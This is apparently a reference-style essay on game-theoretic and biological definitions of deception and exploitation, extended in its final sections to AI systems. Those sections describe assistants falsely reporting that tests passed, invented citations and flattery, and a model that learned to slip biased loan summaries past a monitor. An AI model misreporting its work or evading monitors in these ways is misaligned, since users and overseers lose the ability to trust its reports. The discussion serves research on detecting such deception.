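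Another reader questioned Martínez's idea that we can judge a signal only as part of one code shared by one sender and one receiver. Real populations have many senders, and most use a signal in a way that reliably helps anyone who takes it at face value. A few use the same signal to steer other people's behaviour. Their use differs from the usual one because listeners who respond to it in the usual way don't get the usual benefit. Listeners can't easily tell these senders from the others, so they must put up with being misled, trust everyone less, or spend effort finding out whom to trust.

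The reader's description resembles McWhirter's idea of misuse, but it also includes the harm to everybody else who relies on the signal. If a listener trusts everyone less, honest senders lose influence. Considering only the channel between one sender and one receiver leaves out this harm, so their exchange can be fair to both of them while damaging a signal that others depend on. The midpoint females don't damage the signal in this way, because they all follow the same strategy and there are no senders more honest than they are whose reputation they could exploit.

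## Compared with what is the receiver exploited?

At the sender's best equilibrium in the three-state game, the male's average payoff is 8.67. Skyrms counts this as a loss because the male would get 10 if he knew each female's type, whereas Martínez considers it a good result for both players. They agree about the payoffs but compare them with different alternatives. Much of the dispute about functional deception is about which comparison is right and whether the receiver's losses belong in the definition at all.

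### Whether the receiver has to lose

Skyrms's definition requires the sender to benefit at the receiver's expense. But Fallis and Lewis quote him as allowing that one could argue over whether to include the receiver's loss, and adding, "I do not think that much hangs on the choice."

He is right relative to his own baseline, full disclosure. In cheap talk, payoffs depend only on the state and the act. If a signal gives the sender more than she would get under full disclosure, the receiver must have chosen a different act from the one he would choose if he knew the state. He therefore gets a lower payoff than he would under full disclosure, unless the two acts are tied for best. The clause requiring that the receiver lose makes a difference only in the case of such ties.

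In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, the biologists Searcy and Nowicki (2005) define deception without requiring that the receiver lose anything. They call a signal deceptive when the receiver responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, X is not the case, and the response benefits the signaller. They added the benefit condition to an earlier definition by Mitchell, which didn't distinguish deception from a signaller's honest mistake. They argue that "benefit" means an increase in fitness to an evolutionary biologist, so the condition doesn't depend on a human observer's opinion of what is good for an animal.

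Fallis and Lewis give two arguments against requiring a loss. One is that we often deceive people for their own good, as when we tell a white lie to spare someone upsetting news. This is convincing about people, but the signalling game can't represent it directly. Someone who is spared bad news is better off because he doesn't know it. In the game, a receiver's payoff depends only on the state and his act, so knowing the state can never hurt him.

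The nearest equivalent in the three-state game occurs in the mixed equilibrium. A terrestrial female who sends B, the signal that amphibious females mostly use, misleads the male by lowering the probability of her true type from 1/3 to 2/9. He still gets 8 from her on the beach, though he would get more if he knew her type. Without signals, he would have gone to the water and got nothing.

Fallis and Lewis give more weight to their other argument, that the receiver's loss does nothing to explain why anyone sends a misleading signal. This is right about senders, but deception also depends on receivers responding to the signal. If they do worse by responding than by ignoring it, selection or learning will weaken the response until sending the signal no longer benefits the sender. The receiver's loss can therefore explain why deception stops.

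Only some losses put pressure on the receiver to change strategy. A male who gets 8 instead of 10 has no strategy that would reveal the female's type, so the missing 2 creates no such pressure. Fallis and Lewis's argument therefore counts against defining exploitation by the loss Skyrms had in mind, but not against defining it by a loss relative to what the receiver would get by ignoring the signals.

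This is a good reason to treat "deceptive" and "exploitative" as different descriptions. A signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and persists because of what the sender gains. A receiver is exploited if the sender gains from an arrangement that leaves him with less than he would otherwise have had, and we can't apply this idea until we say what "otherwise" means. (Birch uses "exploitation" for something else, which doesn't require a loss.)

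Searcy and Nowicki already make a similar separation. They apply "deceit" to particular uses of a signal, but judge the signal's reliability by how receivers do on average. For example, larger male frogs tend to have deeper calls, but the correlation is often fairly weak. A male's call is "honest on average" if a female who benefits from a large mate does better by choosing by pitch than by ignoring it, even though some of the calls she hears may be deceptive.

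### Full disclosure or silence

The male's payoff at the sender's best equilibrium is 8.67. He is exploited compared with full disclosure, which would give him 10 (1.33 more), but he benefits compared with silence, which would give him 6.67 (2 less).

The full-disclosure baseline makes most sense in the games David Lewis studied, where the players' interests are fully shared. In those games, Skyrms says, information is transmitted perfectly if the receiver acts just as he would if he knew the state directly. Both players want this, so anything less is a failure of communication. When interests diverge, only the receiver wants full disclosure. In the three-state game, moving to it from the sender's best equilibrium would raise the male receiver's average payoff by 1.33 and lower the female sender's by 5.33.

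The receiver may do worse than under full disclosure without anyone benefiting. In Crawford and Sobel's game, both the sender and the receiver would do better on average if the receiver knew the state, so it would be odd to call the receiver's loss exploitation.

Whether a receiver is entitled to full disclosure depends on facts outside the model. A poker player has no right to see her opponent's cards. A used-car buyer might have a legal right to hear about the car's defects, and could then fairly call the seller's silence exploitation even if the car was worth the price. Female fireflies and mating amphibians have no duty to disclose information, so comparing their signals with full disclosure shows how much information the receiver lacks, but not that anyone has wronged him.

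Biologists have mostly used the silence baseline. In *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, Searcy and Nowicki (2019) trace the reason to a debate in the 1970s. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked the idea that animals signal in order to share information, and proposed that signallers try to manipulate receivers to their own advantage. Martínez suspects that philosophers' talk of manipulation owes something to this view. But selection acts on receivers too. If signals were usually false, receivers would do better to ignore them, and signallers could no longer manipulate them. Searcy and Nowicki conclude that at evolutionary equilibrium, signals should be reliable enough for receivers to benefit overall from responding.

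Withholding information is also less likely to count as deception when the baseline is silence. Searcy and Nowicki imagine an animal that calls others when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet when it finds less. The others would be better off if it called every time, but they still benefit from the calls it gives, and it hasn't broken its own convention, so Searcy and Nowicki don't count its silence as deceit. They mention that other biologists, including Marc Hauser, do count an animal's failure to give an expected signal as deception if the animal benefits.

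### Why an adapted receiver cannot lose by listening

A receiver who best responds to the sender's actual strategy can't average less than his silence baseline, whatever that strategy is. Let a₀ be the act he would choose without any signals. After each signal he could still choose a₀, so his best response to that signal must give him at least as much on average as a₀ would. If we weight each signal by how often it arrives and add up, we get

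Σ Pr(m) × (his best average payoff after m) ≥ Σ Pr(m) × (his average payoff from a₀ after m)

where the sums run over all signals m. The right-hand side is his average payoff from always choosing a₀, which is the silence baseline.

At the sender's best equilibrium, for example, a₀ is the act of going to the water. After signal 1, which arrives two thirds of the time, the male goes to the beach and gets 8, when the water would have given him an average of 5. After signal 2, he goes to the water and gets 10, just as he would under a₀. He therefore gains 3 in two thirds of cases, an average gain of 2, which is the difference between 6.67 and 8.67.

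The argument doesn't require an equilibrium, because it holds even if the sender isn't acting in her own interest. It assumes that signals themselves don't lower the receiver's payoff and that he responds to what this sender, or this population of senders, does. It also concerns average payoffs, not individual encounters. A male firefly that flies to a predator loses far more than he would have by ignoring her flash, even if males in general do well by approaching flashes.

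McWhirter considers earlier definitions of deception, including one that equates it with negative value of information, and finds none of them fully adequate. If that value is averaged over everything the sender does, the definition could never apply to an adapted receiver. No signalling equilibrium would then count as exploiting its receiver, however much the sender hides, because the receiver does no worse on average than it would with silence.

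Signals also can't make an adapted receiver less accurate on average by any strictly proper measure. Fallis and Lewis's definition can still apply to him because it concerns one state at a time.

Comparing payoffs with those under silence one state at a time gives strange results, as the local baseline did for alarm calls. At the sender's best equilibrium, amphibious females would count as exploiting the male but terrestrial females wouldn't, even though both types send the same signal and get the same payoff.

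Nothing comparable protects the sender. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on animal communication, a signal can't evolve and last unless senders and receivers both benefit from the information. For senders, this isn't true of every equilibrium. Suppose we keep the receiver's payoffs from the two-state game and change the sender's:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
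|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 10 | 10, 6 |

Without signals, the receiver chooses act 3 and the sender gets 10. But if she has two signals and uses a different one in each state, he chooses act 1 or act 2 accordingly and she gets 5. She can't gain by switching signals in either state, because she would then get 0. This is an equilibrium in which she gets half of what she would get if he ignored her signals.

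Only the receiver can decide to ignore the sender's signals. Whichever signal the sender uses, she does better than she would with the other one, and this is enough to keep both in use. The game is better support than Martínez's own example for his claim that receivers have power over senders. At the receiver's best equilibrium in the three-state game, the females average 4.67, slightly more than the 4 they would get without signals.

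### Receivers who have not adjusted

Fallis and Lewis assume throughout that the receiver best responds to the sender's strategy, because they don't want their examples of deception to depend on a receiver who is ill-informed or irrational. The assumption is reasonable, but it excludes every case in which the receiver would do better on average by ignoring the signals.

Suppose senders in the two-state game used to be honest, sending signal A in state 1 and signal B in state 2. Now they send A in both states, but the receiver still trusts A and chooses act 1. He gets 10 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, an average of 5. If he ignored the signals, he would choose act 3 and get 6.

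Before every sender has switched, there is a stage at which the receiver should already have changed his response but still does better than silence. The table compares a receiver who goes on trusting A with one who adapts:

| Share of senders who always send A | Trusting receiver | Adapted receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 5 | 6 |

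Trust stops being the best response at two thirds but doesn't become worse than ignoring everybody until 80 percent. Between these points, a receiver who trusts is making a mistake but still gains from the signals overall.

The example shows how a receiver can lose, but it is a poor example of a sender profiting from his loss. When every sender sends A and the receiver trusts it, a sender averages 8. If he ignored her, she would get 12 every time, and he would do better too. She keeps sending A in state 2 because he would respond to B with act 2, which gives her nothing.

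False alarms are a clearer case of exploitation. In the earlier example with rare predators, a monkey who ignores all calls loses an average of 0.1 units of food. If the caller gives the alarm every time and he still flees, he loses 1 unit each time, while she gets food she would not have got by keeping quiet. The caller gains and the monkey loses whether the baseline is silence or full disclosure.

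How long this lasts depends on how fast receivers adapt, which the payoffs alone don't determine. Some receivers may have little reason to adapt. Searcy and Nowicki note that unreliable signalling systems may exist if the signals exploit a sensory bias, an existing tendency to respond to certain sights or sounds. For instance, if an animal finds plenty of fruit by approaching anything red, selection could preserve the habit even if approaching a red signal always harms the animal. Comparing its payoff with silence would then give different answers for the signal alone and for the habit as a whole.

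Definitions that take their probabilities from the sender's actual strategy also have trouble with an unadjusted receiver. If the sender sends A in every state, A leaves the probability of each state at 1/2, so it isn't misinformation by Skyrms's measure or misleading by Fallis and Lewis's. Yet the receiver acts as if state 1 were certain, and loses as a result. To say that A misleads him, we need the probabilities that his response was adapted to, which come from the senders' earlier behaviour. Normally we don't need to choose between the two sets of probabilities, because an adapted receiver's response fits the sender's current strategy.

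### The judge who gains nothing

In an influential economic model, the receiver is fully rational and knows exactly how the sender produces her information, but gains nothing from it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 for a wrong decision. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, and the law requires him to report the result honestly.

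With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if he is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
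| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. By assumption, she convicts in this case. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. Without the investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right in 70 cases. The information changes her decision in 60 cases but doesn't make her right more often. As in the argument above, acquitting is her act without signals, and it remains one of her best responses after either result.

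This result follows from the prosecutor's incentives. If the judge strictly preferred to convict whenever the investigation pointed to guilt, the prosecutor could make it a little less reliable and still get the conviction. For example, if the investigation wrongly pointed to guilt for only 2/5 of innocent defendants, the judge would be right 72 percent of the time, but the prosecutor would get 58 convictions instead of 60. Giving wrongful convictions more weight wouldn't help the judge. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 percent likely, the prosecutor could choose a more reliable investigation that led to about 33 convictions and again left her with no gain.

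The females in the three-state game leave the males with a gain of 2 because the females already get their maximum payoff in every state. The prosecutor always benefits from another conviction, so he takes everything above the silence baseline.

When the defendant is innocent, a result that points to guilt lowers the judge's probability for the true state from 0.7 to 0.5, which is misleading by any accuracy measure. It also gets the prosecutor a conviction he wouldn't otherwise have got, so he benefits because the judge is misled. The result is therefore deceptive on the definitions of Skyrms and of Fallis and Lewis. Yet the judge has no false beliefs about the investigation. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that the receiver's beliefs in such models are well calibrated. Of the defendants the judge considers 50 percent likely to be guilty, half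 are guilty.

Whether the prosecutor exploits the judge depends on the baseline. She makes 30 more mistakes per 100 defendants than she would under full disclosure, but does no better or worse than if the prosecutor stayed silent. If the example seems objectionable, the reason may be that 30 innocent people go to prison and neither player's payoff includes their losses.

The prosecutor's success depends on his commitment to report the result honestly. If he could claim that any defendant looked guilty, the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit in this way gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game with the same payoffs. Commitment can therefore help a sender take the whole benefit of communication, although we usually think of it as protecting the receiver.

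The same theory gives another reason not to treat full disclosure as the standard for fair communication. Full disclosure is the best possible outcome for a single receiver, but it may not be for several receivers whose choices affect each other. Kamenica gives the examples of a navigation service that reduces congestion by giving drivers imprecise information about traffic, and a planner who might make everyone better off by revealing only part of what is known about the solvency of banks. In such cases, full disclosure could leave all the receivers worse off, so disclosing less needn't harm anyone.

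### Five cases compared

The table below applies five definitions and both baselines to the main examples. The verdicts are this reference's own calculations, and the writers named might contest some of them. The first three cases involve an amphibious female in the three-state game. She sends signal 1 at the sender's best equilibrium, signal A in the mixed equilibrium, and signal 3 in the midpoint channel with the females randomizing. In the last two cases, a sender in the two-state game sends signal A in state 2. In one, she belongs to the 10 percent of rogues in an otherwise honest population. In the other, all senders now behave this way and the receiver hasn't adjusted.

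| | Sender's best equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium | Midpoint channel | Rogue minority | Unadjusted receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive for Skyrms? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceptive for Fallis and Lewis? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceptive for Godfrey-Smith? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive for McWhirter? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deceptive for Searcy and Nowicki? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
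| Receiver's average payoff | 8.67 | 8.67 | 9.33 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Less than full disclosure? | Yes (10) | Yes (10) | Yes (10) | Yes (10) | Yes (10) |
| Less than silence? | No (6.67) | No (6.67) | No (6.67) | No (6) | Yes (6) |
| Share of the value of full information | 60% | 60% | 80% | 88% | −25% |

The last row shows how far the receiver gets from the silence baseline (0 percent) towards full disclosure (100 percent). The judge in the prosecutor's example would score 0 percent. This share can't be negative for an adapted receiver. It distinguishes arrangements that a yes-or-no test would treat alike, but it doesn't establish what share is fair.

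Some verdicts depend on how we interpret the definitions. For Godfrey-Smith's definition, the table uses Fallis and Lewis's test. In the last case, false uses of A are already so common that the receiver should respond differently. For McWhirter's verdicts, we assume that all females follow the same randomized strategy. Searcy and Nowicki judge a signal's meaning partly by the response to it. Going to the beach is appropriate for a terrestrial or an amphibious female, so they would presumably find nothing false in the first three cases. In the last case, they would find deceit only if A keeps the meaning it had when senders were honest. The verdicts for Skyrms and for Fallis and Lewis on that case would change to "yes" if we used the probabilities the receiver acts on.

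All five definitions agree that the rogue deceives the receiver, yet the receiver gets a larger share of the value of full information in this case than in any other. The definitions disagree about the only case in which the receiver would do better to ignore the signals. A definition of deception therefore can't also measure exploitation, at least if we judge exploitation by the receiver's average payoff.

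The rogues lower that average only slightly because there are few of them. Against rogues alone, the receiver averages 5, less than the 6 he would get by ignoring them. The overall average hides this loss because honest senders give him 10. If he could recognize rogues and ignore them, his overall average would rise from 9.5 to 9.6. Measuring his loss separately for each sender's strategy would fit McWhirter's definition better than full disclosure does, since that definition already compares an individual's use of a signal with the population's.

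This comparison is possible because the receiver learns nothing about the state from knowing that a sender is a rogue. It isn't possible for the amphibious females at the sender's best equilibrium, because a male who could recognize them would already know their type. His payoff from ignoring them would then be the full-disclosure baseline.

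## Carrying the definitions over to AI systems

A coding assistant reporting that its code passed every test fits the sender-receiver game well. The state is whether the code works, the report is the signal, and the user decides whether to release the code or check it first. If the assistant never ran the tests, we may be unable to tell whether it intended to mislead anyone. The same difficulty led biologists to define deception without intention. But biologists can find out whether a false flash gets a firefly more food, while it is much less clear what an AI system gains from a false report.

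### A definition based on animal signals

In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a functional definition that draws on theories of animal signalling. A signal is deceptive if three conditions hold. First, the receiver's act brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, which may be indirect or come much later. Second, the act is rational given the receiver's beliefs, allowing for limits on the receiver's reasoning. Third, the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's own. The receiver can be a person, another AI system or an automated evaluation.

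Chen and colleagues' third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's belief, whereas the accuracy-based definitions compare it with the truth. A receiver can therefore be deceived into believing something true. Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that a drug is unsafe but tells a user that it is safe, because users like reassuring answers. The user ends up with a true belief, yet the assistant has deceived her by this definition. If the assistant had passed on its own mistake, it wouldn't have deceived her, because they would both believe the same thing.

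This separates deception from error simply, but the definition still requires beliefs, even though it doesn't require intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a language model's beliefs are hard to identify at best, and that the evidence may not determine them at all. One of their concerns is that a prompt can seem to change what a model believes instead of inducing it to lie. If a model contradicts an answer it gave in another context, each answer may match what it believed at the time.

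### Telling deception from hallucination

AI researchers use the word "hallucination" for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material. If a model invents a citation because it has no access to the real ones, Chen and colleagues treat this as an error. They still consider it an accident if the citation impresses a user, who then rates the answer highly. Inventing citations becomes deception once the model consistently exploits such falsehoods to gain trust or influence decisions.

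They suggest three observable marks of this kind of strategy:

- The signal becomes more likely as its utility to the signaller increases.
- The signal recurs in similar contexts and grows stronger over time.
- The signal has a significant effect on the receiver's belief, and through it on the receiver's act and the signaller's utility, which researchers can measure by intervening.

A falsehood with all three marks counts as deception, with no need to infer an intention. The marks serve the same purpose as Fallis and Lewis's requirement that a benefit explain why the sender uses a signal.

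The first mark can mislead if researchers don't control for other causes. A model might invent more citations on obscure topics because it has seen fewer real ones, and readers of those topics might also be the least able to check the citations and the most grateful for them. The inventions would then be most common where they benefit the model most, even though the benefit didn't cause them. Researchers could rule this out by keeping the topic fixed and varying what the model gains. In the second mark, "grows stronger over time" has to refer to the model's training, because a model doesn't change from one conversation to the next once its developer has stopped training it.

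Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish deception from what some philosophers call bullshit, which is output produced with indifference to the truth. If that indifference makes answers more engaging, and engagement keeps the model in use, it starts to resemble deception. They tell the two apart by asking whether the gain is a coincidence or results from something the model learned.

### Pooling and the midpoint again

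In the three-state game, we can treat a female's knowledge of her own type as her belief. If an amphibious female sends signal 1 in the sender's best equilibrium, the male goes to the beach and she gets 10. Going to the beach is his best response to his beliefs. He assigns her true type a probability of only 1/2, while she is certain of it. All three conditions hold, so pooling is deceptive.

The same is true of signal 3 in the midpoint channel when the females randomize, although that arrangement gives the male a higher average payoff. The table compares an amphibious female's signals in these two arrangements with the signal she shares with aquatic females at the receiver's best equilibrium.

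| | Male's probabilities after the signal | Her gain over silence | Her gain over her best other signal | Male's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's best equilibrium | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8.67 |
| Midpoint, females randomizing | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 8 | 8 | 9.33 |
| Receiver's best equilibrium | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The last row shows what happens if a definition has no condition about the receiver and no stated baseline for the sender's gain. At the receiver's best equilibrium, the male gets his maximum payoff in every round. But he can't tell amphibious females from aquatic ones, so his belief differs from theirs. Either type would also do worse by sending the other signal. Two thirds of the signals in this equilibrium are therefore deceptive if "gain" means a gain over the other signal, but none are if it means a gain over silence.

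The three marks of strategy don't exclude pooling either. Females send signal 1 when it earns them 10 and never when it would earn them nothing, they do so every time, and replacing it with signal 2 would change both the male's act and their payoff. The midpoint females, by contrast, consistently limit their use of signal 3, even though using it more would raise their payoff. This restraint is the clearest behavioural difference between the two arrangements, but the marks are meant to distinguish strategy from accident, and the use of signal 3 isn't accidental.

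Chen and colleagues could avoid these verdicts by requiring the receiver to hold a false belief, which is how they describe deception in their summary. The male who receives signal 1 correctly believes that the female is terrestrial or amphibious. However, they also list Bayesian persuasion as an example of deception, and the judge in that model has perfectly calibrated beliefs. They therefore seem willing to count selective disclosure as deception even if the receiver believes nothing false.

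### Reflexes and plans

Another way to narrow the definition is to look at how the sender produces the signal. Smith and colleagues adapt the levels of deception that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. Passive deception, such as a stick insect's shape, needs no action. Conditioned deception is a response to a cue, as when an opossum plays dead because it feels threatened. In complex deception, the sender acts to affect somebody else's mental state, as when a poker player bluffs.

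Mitchell separated innate responses from learned ones. Smith and colleagues merge the two because training has no obvious equivalent of the difference between what an animal inherits and what it learns during its lifetime. Their example of a conditioned response in AI is a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model probably responds to the name without trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular.

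Smith and colleagues want to detect only complex deception. They accept that simpler kinds can do harm, and note the worry that flattering chatbots may reinforce users' delusions. But developers can measure flattery from a model's behaviour and train against it. A model that reasons about what its developers believe might behave well whenever it expects a test, so its behaviour alone would be poor evidence of whether it deceives. A test set that mixes reflexive and planned deception could also give confusing results, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

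To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation and see what the sender does. A dog that whines at the door to get out and play may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a conditioned habit. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments with language models, varying the prompt to change what the model believes about its audience.

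Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining deception in structural causal games*, had already tried to formally define deception for learning agents. A structural causal game is a model of which events influence which others and what each agent controls. Ward and colleagues call their definition functional, but they base it on the philosophical literature, where the usual definition requires intention, and they are concerned with agents that deceive to achieve their goals. Causal models suit this purpose because we can use them to ask what a sender would do if the receiver's belief couldn't change. An assistant that would still claim to have run the tests in that case is probably not making the claim to convince the user.

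### Beliefs and desires without a mind

In the 2026 draft *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann tries to keep the structure of intentional deception without claiming that AI systems have minds. Thormann replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. The system must also be able to combine g-beliefs and g-desires freely, so that changing either one can change the behaviour.

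A thermostat has both kinds of state, since its reading and its target temperature vary independently. An alarm call that always triggers the same escape response is evidence of neither, because it ties the information to a single response. Thormann uses "function" in the same historical sense as Artiga and Paternotte, and holds that functions can come from design and training as well as from natural selection.

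On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if its behaviour causes them to have a false belief, or prevents them from having a true one, and the behaviour results from three states of the system. The system g-believes the truth, g-desires them to be mistaken or ignorant, and g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect.

Thormann defends this against definitions that don't mention such states in the deceiver. According to Thormann, Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Leonard Dung requires that the behaviour occur because the false belief serves the system's goals. Suppose that a model has read forum posts claiming that there is a seahorse emoji, represents this as true, and convinces a doubtful user by linking to one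 of the posts. This is deception under Tarsney's definition, and also under Dung's if the model has the goal of pleasing users. Thormann considers it an honest mistake, but acknowledges that Tarsney and Dung weren't trying to define strategic deception.

The example doesn't count against Chen and colleagues' definition, because the user's belief matches the model's. Their third condition already achieves much of what Thormann wants from g-beliefs. Thormann adds the g-desire about the listener's belief, which excludes flattery that a model learned only because contradicting users led to bad ratings.

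The difference matters partly because a system that tracks what its listener knows can tailor its deception to her. Tarsney points out that a system capable of persuading people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever happens inside it. Thormann agrees, but argues that g-beliefs and g-desires are a better sign of that ability than a record of misleading statements.

Thormann's definition would still count pooling as deception if an AI system did it to keep the receiver ignorant. Suppose a system plays the amphibious female, has a separate signal available for each type, and sends the shared signal so that the male won't learn its type. It prevents a true belief because of a g-desire that he remain ignorant. (Thormann's last condition covers only causing a false belief, so we have to extend it to prevention.) The same applies to signal 3 in the midpoint channel. Requiring attitudes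 limits which systems can deceive, but it doesn't help distinguish a fair arrangement from an exploitative one.

It is also uncertain whether current models have the required states. Thormann cites evidence that language models internally represent whether statements are true and what characters in a story believe, but finds too little evidence that such states drive misleading answers. Thormann proposes looking for a representation of the listener acquiring a false belief at the moment the model finishes a deceptive answer, and then disrupting that representation. If the model became worse at deceiving, the representation would be functioning as a g-belief should.

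### What counts as the system's payoff

The definitions by Skyrms and by Fallis and Lewis both require the sender to benefit. In a biological model, the benefit is reproductive success. For an AI system, it could be at least three things: the reward it received in training, the goal in its instructions, or the revenue it earns for its developer. Chen and colleagues use a broad notion of benefit that includes good evaluations and continued use.

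The candidate definitions can classify the same case differently. The table compares two imaginary cases. In the first, a coding assistant falsely reports that it ran the tests. In the second, a shop's sales assistant sells a customer a warranty without mentioning that the product already comes with one.

| Payoff | False report of tests | Hidden free warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Gain, if graders couldn't check such reports | Loss, if graders penalized concealment |
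| Goal in the instructions | Loss, because the user wants working code | Gain, because the shop wants sales |
| Developer's revenue | Gain until users find out | Gain if the shop renews its contract |

If the payoff is the goal in the instructions, the coding assistant doesn't benefit from its false report, so the report can't be deceptive on any definition that requires a benefit. If the payoff is the training reward, those definitions rule out deception by the sales assistant instead.

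Dung's solution, as Thormann describes it, is to attribute to a system whatever goals best explain and predict its behaviour. This risks making the benefit automatic. If we infer from a model's flattery that its goal is to please users, then flattery will count as serving that goal. The attribution is informative only if it also predicts other behaviour, such as what the model does when flattery would not please the user.

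Training reward is probably the best match for payoffs in the evolutionary models, because it changes what the sender does. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, responses that score above average become more likely and those that score below average become less likely, much as strategies do in the replicator dynamics. But reward normally stops when training ends, so a deployed model receives none for a false report, and the benefit that explains the report came during training. Revenue acts more slowly, and on whole models rather than individual responses, since a developer is more likely to keep a profitable model in service and build on it.

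Two of the earlier definitions avoid the problem because they don't mention the sender's benefit. Sobel's compares a message with the others the sender could have sent. It is easier to apply to a language model than to an animal because the model shares a language with its users, so we can ask what they would have believed after a franker answer. But a franker answer is nearly always available, so any summary that leaves the user less certain than the full details would have is deceptive by this standard.

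Godfrey-Smith's test depends on the user's payoffs instead. Suppose the code is broken one time in ten and the user loses 20 hours if she releases broken code. If checking takes one hour, she should stop relying on reports of passing tests once more than 5 percent of them are false. An assistant that always reports success would be wrong 10 percent of the time, so its false reports would undermine the signal. If checking takes three hours, the limit rises to 15 percent. The same assistant would then never give her a reason to start checking, so on Fallis and Lewis's version of the test its false reports aren't deceptive. This is awkward for anyone concerned with oversight, because the test stops counting false reports as deceptive when they are hardest to check.

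### Training in place of selection

For Artiga and Paternotte, whether a model deceives depends on whether it gives misleading answers because they misinform. Reinforcement learning can produce such answers. If graders rated false reports highly because they believed them, and training therefore made such reports more common, the reports have the function of misinforming graders. A user who later reads one is like a harmless animal that sees a hog-nosed snake play dead. The behaviour that misinforms her developed because it misinformed others, and on a historical account that can still be deception.

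Much of what a language model does comes from an earlier stage of training, in which it learns to predict text written by people. A false claim learned at this stage persists because it matched the text, and whether anyone believed it played no part. Even a sentence that a human liar wrote to mislead doesn't automatically have that function when a model repeats it. It may acquire the function later if reinforcement learning favours the sentence for its effect on graders.

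Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. A model summarizes loan applications, and another copy of it reads the summary and makes the decision. The training data reward the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalizes any explicit mention of nationality. The model learns to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which gets past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think this could be a plan to conceal information or a reflex, and they expect it is a reflex because the training was so narrow.

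The functional definitions don't need an answer to that question, but they disagree for other reasons. If we can credit the monitor with a belief that nationality played no role, the summary seems to be deceptive under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the monitor's error benefits the model and the model's own representation presumably differs from the monitor's. Artiga and Paternotte's revised definition requires a false representation. A monitor that checks only for explicit mentions of nationality correctly registers their absence, so the model may merely be hiding the truth from it. The applicants lose most, but they aren't players in this game.

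Birch's definition depends partly on the receiver's history. A programmer releases code after reading a report that it passed its tests, because similar reports from colleagues have usually been true. A false report from an assistant exploits this habit, regardless of what the assistant represents. But Birch also requires that selection maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the payoffs from this response, so the assistant's training history matters here too.

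### Whether identical copies can misuse a signal

A sender misuses a signal, in McWhirter's sense, only by using it differently from the rest of the population. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If the population consists of these copies and they all work under the same instructions, none departs from the norm, so by this definition they can't deceive anyone, however often their reports are false.

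We could instead include everyone who writes such reports. Suppose 95 percent of human programmers' reports of passing tests are true, but only 80 percent of the model's are. If the model writes a tenth of all the reports, 6.5 percent of them are false overall, compared with 20 percent of its own, so it misuses the signal when it makes a false report. If it writes nine tenths of them, 18.5 percent are false overall and the difference has almost disappeared. If it writes all of them, there is no misuse left, even though the model is no more reliable than before.

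Copies of a model can also behave differently because their instructions differ. If one shop instructs its assistant to hide defects, that assistant can exploit trust that honest copies have earned elsewhere. Here it makes sense to treat a model and its instructions together as one sender. But a model's answers also vary because its word choice is partly random. As with the females in the mixed equilibrium, the verdict then depends on whether every copy hides the defect one time in ten or one copy in ten always hides it.

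All of these definitions become harder to apply when users haven't adjusted to a model. A firefly's prey may have had many generations to adapt to her, but a developer can replace a model within months. Users may still be treating the new model as if it were as reliable as the previous one, or as human colleagues.

### What developers count as deception

Developers who test their own models can avoid most of these questions by counting particular kinds of misrepresentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. The first checks the model's final message after a coding task for misleading claims, such as false reports about completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. In the second, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this.

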